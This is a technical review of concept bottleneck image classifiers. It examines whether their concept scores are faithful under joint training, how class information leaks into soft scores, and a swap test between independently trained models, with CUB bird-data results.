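# Are the Concepts in Concept Bottleneck Models Faithful? Shortcut Encoding under Joint Training and How to Test for It

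## What a concept bottleneck model is and what faithful concepts would mean

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first scores the input on a list of properties that people have named in advance, such as "grey legs" or "black wings", and then computes a label from those scores alone. The named properties are the concepts, and the layer that holds their scores is the bottleneck. The design is attractive because a person can read the scores and see what a decision was based on.

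Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, follow a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a dark bird, through such a model. The first part of the model, the concept detector, uses the pixels to score 112 concepts from 0 to 1. Five separately trained detectors all gave this bird at least 0.99 for black plumage, black wings, black eyes and small size, and at most 0.01 for yellow plumage. The second part, the head, is linear in their models. It computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each of 200 species and predicts the species with the highest total, which here was the Shiny Cowbird. A user would read this as something like "small, black all over, no yellow, therefore Shiny Cowbird".

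When the answer is wrong, the user can compare each concept score with the photograph and look for the one that caused the error. This assumes that the "black wings" score measures whether the bird has black wings.

The detector g maps an input x to k concept scores, the head f maps those scores to a label, and the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the architecture and gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to k units, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

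A concept score can take three forms. The detector outputs a logit, which is an unbounded real number. A sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability, and a threshold, usually 0.5, converts the probability into a hard score of 0 or 1. Logits and probabilities are both called soft scores. The choice matters because a hard score records only a yes or no, while a soft score can also differ between two images that both get a "yes". Koh and colleagues fed logits to the head in their jointly trained bird classifier. When they fed it probabilities instead, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which they suspected was because the sigmoid makes optimisation harder.

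### Three ways to train the two parts

The training data consist of inputs x, each with concept labels c and a label y. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes.

In independent training, the detector learns to predict the concept labels from the images, and the head learns to predict the label from the true concept labels. The head receives the detector's scores only at test time. Sequential training starts with the same detector but trains the head on the detector's outputs, so the head can adapt to how they differ from the true concept labels. The label still isn't used to train the detector.

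Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise, over the training set,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second sums the penalties for wrong scores on each concept j, weighted by λ, the concept-supervision weight. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the label loss flows back through the head and changes the detector wherever that helps to predict the label.

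On the bird task, Koh and colleagues obtained these error rates:

| Scheme | What the head learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | scores of a finished detector | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | scores of a detector still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training cut the species error by about four points without increasing concept error, which makes it appealing. But neither column shows where the improvement came from.

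### Interventions

The bottleneck also lets a user change a decision through an intervention, which replaces a predicted concept score with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sparrow whose "striped chest" the detector misses, so the head predicts the wrong species. When the user switches the concept on, the prediction becomes correct.

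When the head takes logits, a concept's true label of 0 or 1 does not determine which logit to substitute, because a logit can be any real number. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and the 95th if it was present. They also corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour units. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

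An intervention changes a concept score inside the model, so it shows how the prediction depends on that score, not what would happen if the knee or the bird itself were different. Interventions also don't help every user. In two studies with 705 participants, Bogani and colleagues found that the models improved people's accuracy only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and the participants actively worked with them.

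### The bird data and their species-level labels

Much of the evidence about these models comes from one data set, CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a note of how certain the annotator was. A single crowdworker who was not a birder labelled each image. The labels are noisy because workers can disagree about details such as whether a belly is red or reddish-brown.

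Koh and colleagues handled the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Later work has largely kept this method. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends it by arguing that the original labels are too noisy and that the vote improves performance.

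The vote removes real variation along with the noise. Males and females of a species can look different, and so can young and adult birds. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch still gets a label for leg colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the original marks and found agreement on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose to about 84% when they counted only the marks the annotator was certain of. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator had seen an attribute that the species-level label lists as absent.

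Every bird of a species now has the same 112 labels, and no two species share a full set. So a model could recognise the species first and then output the attributes that go with it. It would reach 100% concept accuracy without using the legs to score leg colour. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector that followed the visible evidence would agree with the species-level labels on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, so a detector that scores well above that must be using cues to the species.

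The exact figure is only approximate, because the original marks are one worker's judgment and a good detector may agree with the vote where the worker made a mistake. But no detector can see legs that are behind a branch, and a concept error of 3% allows for very few attributes that the photograph does not show.

### Why accuracy does not settle faithfulness

Two properties that people want from a concept bottleneck model are easy to measure. Label accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label, and concept accuracy is the share of concept scores that match the concept labels after thresholding. A test set alone does not show what the detector responds to or how the head uses the detector's output.

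Label accuracy is the poorest guide to whether a model's concepts are faithful. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that keep a pretrained network fixed and learn only a projection from its internal activations to concepts. When they replaced the learned projections with random ones, which don't represent any concepts, the models still reached competitive label accuracy. With enough random projections, the final classifier can recover most of the information the network encoded and use it to predict the label.

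Concept accuracy is more informative, but a detector can output the right value based on the wrong evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" did not single out the leg. This happened under both independent and joint training, so the label loss cannot be the only cause. The evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers doubted whether saliency methods suit these models.

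The head learns what a concept score means from the scores it receives in training. Suppose the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, the head then learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. A user who inspects the beak and corrects the score therefore gives the head a value with a different meaning from the one it learned. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accordingly lists, beside the two accuracies, intervenability, which is whether predictions improve as the model receives more true concept values. The two accuracies do not predict intervenability. When Koh and colleagues swapped a three-layer head for a linear one on the knee x-rays, both accuracies stayed about the same, but interventions helped less, and they could not explain why.

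A concept is faithful, then, when its score measures the named property and the head uses the score as a measure of that property. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead apply the word only to the detector, which they call faithful if it recovers the true concepts as well as possible on the task's data. A detector can meet this definition even when the head relies on other information in its scores.

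### Leakage, shortcuts and relabelling

Leakage is information in the concept scores, about the label or about other concepts, that the true concept values do not contain. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, and a head given only those values could do no better than 50%. Instead of training jointly, they trained the detector first, fixed it, and then trained a head on its probabilities. The head reached 69%. The probability of being a 4 depends on how close an image lies to the detector's boundary for 4s, and that distance correlates with parity.

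Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is its score and Y is the label. The score leaks label information if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), and it leaks information about another concept j if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Whether concept scores count as leaking depends on the baseline they are compared with. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compares a model's soft scores with its own hard scores, so by definition hard scores cannot leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the concept labels as the baseline, but CUB has two sets of them. The species-level labels together determine the species, so no set of scores could contain more information about it. The original per-image labels contain far less information about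 the species, and the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on them identified it correctly 37.5% of the time. Scores that identify the species in 70% of images therefore appear to leak when compared with the per-image labels, but not when compared with the species-level labels.

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property that the concept names. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez imagine a data set in which wings always appear against a blue background. Even with full concept labels, a detector for "wings" could respond to the blue, and if winged things also share a label, the head would still predict that label well. This need not involve leakage, because as long as blue and wings coincide perfectly, the score contains the same information as the true concept value. The fault can't be detected until the data include wings against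 another background, such as green. Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating shortcuts and leakage as the same problem, because shortcuts occur in all kinds of deep networks, with or without concepts.

Relabelling occurs when the detector separates the right properties but swaps their names or inverts their scores. For example, the unit named "grey legs" might respond to black wings, and the unit named "black wings" to grey legs. If the head's weights for the two units are also swapped, every prediction stays the same. With a linear head, inversion can also leave predictions unchanged, because replacing a score s with 1 − s, changing its weight from w to −w and adding w to the constant term gives the same total. The label loss is therefore the same for all these versions. Only the concept loss penalizes a mismatch between a unit and its name, and that penalty weakens as λ shrinks.

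Theorists sometimes treat such a model as correct. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) says a model has the "intended semantics" if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and reversible recoding, such as negation, provided the head matches in the same way. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) counts permuted concepts as equivalent once someone renames them. This is reasonable for judging whether training found the right distinctions, but it doesn't help a user who reads a high score for "grey legs" and checks the legs when the score was about the wings. The same mismatch arises with a head from another training run that learned the names in a different order, and the swap test between independently trained models exploits it.

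## How class information gets into the concept scores

Joint training cut the species error on the bird task by about four points and left the concept error almost unchanged. The label loss can produce a gain like this by changing the concept scores in ways that thresholding hides. Two images can both get a "yes" for black wings, one with a score of 0.95 and the other with 0.75, and the head can use the difference to tell their species apart.

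### What the label loss does to a concept score

Take a linear head that receives probabilities. For one training image, the derivative of the joint loss with respect to sⱼ, the score of concept j, is

Σₘ (pₘ − yₘ) wₘⱼ + λ (sⱼ − cⱼ) / (sⱼ(1 − sⱼ))

Here pₘ is the model's probability for class m, yₘ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and wₘⱼ is the head's weight from concept j to class m. Training reduces the loss by moving the score in the direction opposite to the sign of this derivative.

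The λ term comes from the concept loss and depends only on the score and the concept label cⱼ. The sum comes from the label loss and does not contain cⱼ. So the label loss pushes the score up or down according to the image's class, whether or not the concept is present.

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and both have the concept. Let w be the head's weight for A minus its weight for B, and assume w > 0. For an image of class A, the sum equals −p_B·w, so the label loss raises the score. For an image of class B, it equals p_A·w, so the label loss lowers the score. The concept loss raises both scores, with a gradient of size λ/s. The score of a B image therefore falls as long as p_A·w is greater than λ/s. As the model gets better at recognising B, p_A shrinks, and the score settles where p_A·w equals λ/s.

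If w is zero, the label loss doesn't push the scores. But a randomly initialised detector will almost never give the two classes exactly the same average score, so the head can reduce the label loss by moving w in whichever direction fits the accidental difference. A larger w then pushes the scores further apart. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe this as co-adaptation between detector and head. Which class gets the higher score depends on the starting weights, so a second training run can produce the opposite code.

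The concept loss does little to stop this. It penalises a score that predicts its concept badly, but it has no separate penalty for other information in the score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models therefore lack a real bottleneck, and that in the worst case the unit for one concept could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept objective. That is a little too strong for a single probability, because the concept loss keeps pushing scores towards 1 for present concepts and 0 for absent ones, and scores that reached these values could carry no other information. But training stops before they do, so the label loss can still use the remaining variation in the scores to encode class information.

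### An example with two species

Suppose species A and B are equally common and have the same true value for every concept, including black wings. A head that receives the true values can only guess between the two species, so its label loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per image (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

If the detector scores black wings at 0.95 for both species, the loss on that concept is −ln 0.95, or 0.05. If the score for species B drops to 0.75, the loss for that species rises to −ln 0.75, or 0.29, and the average over the two species rises by about 0.118, to 0.17. The head can now distinguish the species, so the label loss can fall by as much as 0.693. If it falls by the full amount, the joint loss goes down whenever 0.118λ is less than 0.693, or λ is below about 5.9. Concept accuracy doesn't change because both scores are still above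 0.5.

This assumes that the head can separate 0.95 from 0.75. A linear head can do it by placing its boundary at 0.85, but it needs a large weight. With a weight of 50, the two scores become logits of +5 and −5, and the remaining label loss is under 0.01. With a weight of 5, the logits are only ±0.5, the label loss falls by just 0.22, and the split lowers the total loss only while λ is below about 1.9. Anything that keeps the head's weights small, such as a penalty on their size, therefore reduces the benefit of this code. The example also assumes that the detector can pick up some difference between the species in the photographs.

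A smaller gap between the scores adds less to the concept loss. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.90, the concept loss rises by less than 0.03. With a head that separates them perfectly, the split then lowers the total loss for λ up to about 26, but the head needs weights four times as large. This threshold also depends on whether the software sums the concept losses, as in the formula for joint training, or averages them. Averaging over 112 concepts divides the loss increase from changing one concept by 112, which raises the threshold for the larger gap from 5.9 to more than 650.

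Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the bird data, after searching for the value that gave the highest label accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high. At that value, the split adds about 0.001 to the concept term of the loss and can take up to 0.69 off the label term. Their search can't rule out a code like this one, because the code improves label accuracy without changing concept accuracy. The incentive is weaker on the real data than in the example, because no two species share all 112 species-level labels, so a head could in principle separate them using accurate concept scores alone. Extra information helps mainly where the detector makes mistakes or gives similar species nearly the same scores.

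### A task with one concept missing

Mahinpei and colleagues showed early on how much information a jointly trained model can pass through its concept scores. They drew three independent numbers x, y and z and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts were "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive", and the label was whether at least two of the three numbers were positive. They then trained a joint model with only the x and y concepts, so it had no unit and no concept labels for z.

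The true values of the x and y concepts determine the label when they agree. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the label depends entirely on z, so a classifier that receives only these two values can be right at most 75% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues give this maximum as about 83%, but that would be correct only if the classifier had to guess in a third of cases. They also measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on the true x and y values reached 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, the highest possible with those values alone. The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999.

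So the information about z had to be in the scores for x and y. To check, the researchers tried to predict whether z was positive from each score alone. A score that contained information only about its own concept would give an AUC of 0.5, but the two scores gave 0.75 and 0.74. They still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. The code may have resembled the one in the two-species example. When x is positive and y is not, the detector can give "x is positive" a high score if z is positive and a middling score if z isn't.

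Mahinpei and colleagues added a third unit without a concept label, hoping that it would represent z, but this did not stop the leakage. The unit represented z in only some training runs, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and the x and y scores still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. An incomplete set of concepts made the leakage worse, but leakage also occurred in a model with labels for all three concepts, where every score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of at least 0.63.

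### Why sequential training does not remove leakage

Class information can get into the concept scores even under sequential training, which keeps the label gradient out of the detector. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model this way, and it predicted digit parity with 69% accuracy from its scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The head could use these scores because an image's distance from each concept's boundary correlated with the digit's parity.

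To see where this correlation came from, the researchers looked at each image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. This position alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. The two concept scores retained much of this information, since the position had a correlation of −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5".

Another of their experiments shows the geometry more clearly. The inputs were points in a plane divided into three concept regions, and the boundary between the two labels cut across these regions. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The detector got the concept right for 87.0% of points, and a head trained on its unbounded outputs predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the coordinates directly. The detector had distorted the plane only slightly, so the head could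 still learn the label boundary from its outputs. Passing the outputs through a sigmoid distorted the plane more and reduced label accuracy to 89.5%, still well above what the true concepts allow.

The effect grows with the number of scores, and the concepts don't even need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of digit images with random planes and used "which side of this plane is the image on?" as a concept. They then predicted parity for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

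| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% from the pixels. The true values of the random concepts carry some information about the digit, so the rise in the middle column isn't leakage in the sense used here. The gap between the two columns comes from the extra information in the soft scores, and it grows from 3 points to 14.

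A proposition in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) explains why large numbers of scores behave this way. Suppose a pretrained network represents each image by d numbers, from which a linear classifier can separate the classes. If a model computes its concept scores as random linear combinations of those numbers, then a number of scores proportional to d is enough, with high probability, to keep the classes separable, whatever the scores are named. With d independent combinations, the head can recover the original d numbers by solving d equations in d unknowns.

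Sequential training still leaks much less than joint training in some cases. Margeloiu and colleagues compared the two on the knee x-rays by building models with a single concept in the bottleneck, one for each of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model's error in predicting the arthritis grade with that of a predictor given only the true value of the same concept. The sequential models matched that predictor or had errors lower by at most 0.09 of a grade, while the joint models had errors lower by 0.11 to 0.36. With only the tenth concept, a joint model had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the true value of that concept and 0.42 for a joint model with all ten. The single unit therefore carried nearly as much information about the grade as the full bottleneck, even though λ was 1 in these models, which is not an especially weak setting.

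The sequential models' small advantage may not be leakage, since a continuous score can represent the severity of bone spurs more finely than a radiologist's few categories. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues' sequential and independent models had nearly the same species error, although only the sequential head could learn to use the detector's soft scores. A sequential head can use only the class information already in those scores, while joint training also changes the detector so that the scores contain more of it.

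### Scores that can hold more than the concept

When λ is small, training penalizes leakage only weakly, but a model's design can encourage leakage too. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies several such causes: concept scores that are too expressive, a concept set that omits information relevant to the label, and a head too simple for the real relation between concepts and label.

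A yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit of information, but a real-valued score can carry far more. This extra capacity is a bigger problem when the head receives logits. Logits of 6 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999994, so the concept loss is nearly zero for both, but the head receives two very different numbers. In the two-species example, giving one species a 6 and the other a 12 raises the average concept loss by only about 0.001, and λ would have to exceed 560 for that penalty to outweigh the reduction in task loss. The weaker penalty on leakage could partly explain why Koh and colleagues' joint bird classifier made fewer errors with logits than with probabilities.

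Experiments in which the concepts are useless for the task isolate the effect. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data sets whose concept labels contained no information about the class label. A model with soft scores still classified accurately, but its accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, the level of chance, when the researchers thresholded the scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffled real concept labels among the training images, so that each image got another image's concepts. A model trained on these labels should do no better than chance. One type of model, whose head took continuous concept activations as input, leaked strongly under this test.

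However, thresholding a soft score removes information about how certain the detector is, which the head can legitimately use as evidence when an image is ambiguous. The 2022 experiments included data sets built so that this uncertainty mattered. On those, thresholded scores did better when the researchers ran the detector repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off, which restored some of the uncertainty.

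### Incomplete concept sets

A concept set is complete when the true concepts contain everything in the input that helps predict the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y. A set of animal concepts without "scales" is incomplete if one of the classes is "reptile". He argues that real data sets are usually incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant property in advance. He also uses this incompleteness to defend some leakage as necessary.

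Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the scores add about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. If the true concepts determine the label, leakage is zero whatever the detector does. Otherwise, the label loss is lower when the scores supply the missing information, which need not be related to the names of the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that improves its prediction of the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

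Almudévar and colleagues tested incomplete concept sets on Shapes3D, a dataset of artificial images of simple objects in a room. The label was the object's shape. They omitted the floor and wall colours, which were related to the label, and the orientation, which was not. The remaining concepts were poor predictors of shape. Two kinds of model that give the head only yes-or-no concept values reached about 30% label accuracy. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model scored 100% on both of the usual measures, label accuracy and concept accuracy, even though its label predictions must have come mostly from something other than the concepts.

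The researchers then estimated how much the concept scores revealed about the omitted properties beyond what the true concepts did. The scores removed 18% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour and, more surprisingly, 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was useless for predicting the label. The label gradient doesn't explain the orientation result. Neural networks often keep information about the input unless something in training removes it, and neither the label loss nor the concept loss does that directly.

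Adding concepts helps when they explain more of the label, but can hurt when they only give the scores more capacity to carry other information. In simulations with known amounts of leakage, Makonnen and colleagues generally estimated more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200. They suggest that a narrow bottleneck increases the potential for leakage, but they constructed the scores by formula and did not train a detector, so the simulations are weak evidence of what training would do. The random-plane experiment suggests that adding concepts can increase leakage, since each added soft score gives the head more information about the input.

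### A head that is too simple

Leakage can also pay when the concepts determine the label completely, if the head can't compute the rule that connects them. Suppose a bird belongs to species A when it has exactly one of two properties, a striped chest or a curved beak, and to species B when it has both or neither. A linear head that receives the true values can get at most three of the four combinations right. But a jointly trained detector can adjust its scores until a linear head works:

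| Striped chest | Curved beak | Scores | Sum | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | B |
| yes | no | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 | A |
| no | yes | 0.45 and 0.95 | 1.40 | A |
| yes | yes | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | B |

The head adds the two scores and predicts species A when the sum is above 1.25. The prediction is always correct, and so is every concept after thresholding. But the chest score now depends on the beak. A striped chest gets 0.95 on a bird with a straight beak and 0.55 on a bird with a curved one, because the chest detector does part of the reasoning that was supposed to happen in the head, where it can be inspected.

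If the four combinations are equally common, these scores raise the concept loss by about 0.55 compared with scoring every present concept 0.95 and every absent one 0.05. The label loss can fall by up to 0.69, so this encoding can lower the total loss when λ is below about 1.3. With a hidden layer, the head could compute the rule from the true values, and training would not push the detector to distort them. However, a linear head is easier to read, since each concept has one weight per class. With the linear head, correcting the concepts can also make the prediction wrong. If a user enters 1 and 1 for a bird with both properties, the sum is 2 and the prediction switches from the right species to the wrong one.

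This might partly explain why interventions on the knee x-rays helped less when Koh and colleagues used a linear head, although they didn't test this explanation.

### Concept embedding models

Some later designs, such as concept embedding models, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score to keep label accuracy high when the concept set is incomplete. The usual concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. The head receives the mixed vectors. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, for example, it receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

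The extra room in a concept embedding model's vectors makes leakage easier because the concept loss acts on the predicted probability, not on everything in the vector. Suppose the model gives black wings a probability of 1 for two different birds. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model that uses probabilities, the head would receive the same number for both. In a concept embedding model, it receives each image's "present" vector, and these vectors can differ in any way that helps predict the species. Replacing a predicted probability with the true value doesn't remove the difference, because the vector it selects still comes from the image.

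Almudévar and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about omitted properties the two designs removed, beyond what the true concepts explain, and compared them with an ordinary network. MPI3D is another collection of images of simple objects, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes:

| Data set | Omitted property | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding |
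|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | related to label | 35.0% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| MPI3D | unrelated to label | 11.3% | 7.4% | 15.5% |
| Shapes3D | related to label | 45.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Shapes3D | unrelated to label | 42.7% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | related to label | 19.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% |
| CUB | related to label | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The embedding models retained more in most rows, and on MPI3D and CIFAR-10 they retained more than a network with no concept training. The label-related properties in Shapes3D were an exception, and the designs barely differed on the bird data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found about twice as much leakage in a concept embedding model as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model (0.098 against 0.052 on a score for extra label information), but each figure comes from a single training run. The vectors make more leakage possible, but the amount that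 occurs depends on the data and on what the concept set leaves out.

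## The swap test between independently trained models

Two training runs can encode the same hidden class information in opposite ways, and each head learns only its own detector's code. A head that receives scores from the other model's detector may therefore confuse species that it normally tells apart. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez base a test on this effect, attaching one model's detector to another model's head and measuring how much label accuracy falls.

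A forerunner of the swap test is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015 for ordinary networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) connected the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. They had to put a small trainable layer between the two halves because the order of the units in an ordinary network is arbitrary, and even two networks that differ only in that order won't work if connected directly. With the extra layer, stitching together networks trained from different starting weights raised the error by at most about 3 points, an increase they called the stitching penalty.

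A concept bottleneck model shouldn't need such a layer. If unit 17 measures grey legs in every model with the same concept list, any model's head should work with any other model's detector scores unchanged. A large fall in accuracy after a direct swap therefore suggests that units with the same name measure different things in different models.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Train M models separately on the same data, with the same concepts in the same order.
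2. Run each detector on the test images and keep its concept scores.
3. Give each detector's scores to each head, without any further training, and record the label accuracy.
4. Put the results in an M × M matrix, with one row per detector and one column per head.

The diagonal of the matrix contains the matched accuracies, and the other cells contain the swapped ones. Five models give 5 matched and 20 swapped accuracies. The heads are small and each detector has to run only once, so nearly all of the compute goes into training the models.

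Let Acc(b→a) be the label accuracy of detector b with head a. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez define two measures for each pair:

swap drop = Acc(a→a) − Acc(b→a)

relative retention = Acc(b→a) / Acc(a→a)

Both measures keep head a and replace its detector. If head a is right on 80% of images with its own detector and on 60% with detector b, the swap drop is 20 points and the relative retention is 75%. Retention makes it easier to compare tasks with different matched accuracies, but neither measure corrects for chance accuracy. A head with perfect matched accuracy on four equally common classes would still retain about 25% if the new scores carried no information about the class. With 200 equally common species, it would retain about 0.5%.

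### A toy case with two concepts

Suppose there are four equally common classes of bird, defined by whether the legs are grey and whether the wings are black. One model has a faithful detector, and its head assigns each combination of scores to the right class. The table shows what this head predicts when it receives scores from three detectors. Each pair of numbers gives the scores for "grey legs" and "black wings", in that order.

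| Class | Grey legs | Black wings | Another faithful detector | Detector that exchanges the concepts | Detector that inverts "grey legs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0, 0 → A | 0, 0 → A | 1, 0 → B |
| B | yes | no | 1, 0 → B | 0, 1 → C | 0, 0 → A |
| C | no | yes | 0, 1 → C | 1, 0 → B | 1, 1 → D |
| D | yes | yes | 1, 1 → D | 1, 1 → D | 0, 1 → C |
| Swapped accuracy | | | 100% | 50% | 0% |

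If a detector exchanges the two concepts, the head still classifies A and D correctly, because those birds have both properties or neither. If a detector inverts "grey legs", the head misclassifies every bird, because the inversion always turns one class into another. Both detectors would still reach 100% accuracy with their own heads, which learned to undo the exchange or the inversion.

The swapped accuracy of 0% is below the 25% expected from guessing. If the scores contained no information about the class, the head would do about as well as guessing. Accuracy this far below chance therefore suggests that the scores still contain that information, but under the wrong concept names.

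The average over many pairs of models can hide how individual pairs behave. Two concepts can be ordered and inverted in eight ways. If each training run produces one of the eight at random, one pair in eight will score 100%, two will score 50% and five will score 0%. The mean is exactly 25%, the same as for guessing, although no single pair scores 25%. It is therefore worth reading the individual cells of the matrix and testing more than two models, since two might match by luck. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give much the same explanation for the wide spread they found on artificial images with weak concept supervision.

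Now suppose the head's own detector is not faithful. In the training photographs, every bird with grey legs stands beside a pond, and the "grey legs" score responds to the water. If the replacement detector has learned the same shortcut, swapped accuracy is 100%. The swap test compares training runs, so it can't detect a fault they share.

### Reading the rows and the diagonal

Swapped accuracy can be low because the detector and head are incompatible, or because the detector recognises concepts poorly. The matrix helps distinguish these explanations. A poor detector lowers its entire row, including the diagonal cell. If the detectors and heads have co-adapted, the diagonal cells are higher than the other cells in the same row.

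A simple additive model makes this more precise:

Acc(b→a) = m + d_b + h_a + κ (the last term only if a = b)

Here m is a baseline, d_b is the quality of detector b, h_a is the quality of head a, and κ is the advantage of a detector and head that trained together. Substituting this into the definition of the swap drop gives

swap drop = κ + d_a − d_b

Moving a head from a strong detector to a weak one causes a drop even if κ is zero. Moving it from a weak detector to a strong one makes the drop negative and the retention greater than 100%. A single swap drop is therefore a poor measure of co-adaptation, but the mean over all pairs is a good one because each detector is the original as often as it is the replacement, so the quality terms cancel.

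One can also keep the detector and replace the head, which means comparing cells within a row. The difference Acc(b→b) − Acc(b→a) equals κ + h_b − h_a, so it doesn't depend on the detector's quality. Its mean over all pairs equals the mean swap drop, but its spread is smaller whenever the heads vary less than the detectors do.

### Results on the bird data

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez applied the test to CUB, with the usual 200 species and 112 species-level concepts. They used 4,794 images for training, 1,200 for validation and 5,794 for testing. The detector was Inception-v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The head was linear and took probabilities as input. They used joint training with λ = 1 to train five models for 100 epochs each, with different random seeds.

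Matched accuracy averaged 70.7% and swapped accuracy 70.2%, and the mean swap drop was 0.49 points with a standard deviation of 2.65. Oracle-head accuracy was 99.5%. Concept agreement was 95.7%, so a typical image had about five wrong concepts out of 112. The full matrix of label accuracies, in percent, was:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
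| Detector 2 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Detector 3 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Detector 4 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
| Detector 5 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 67.5 |

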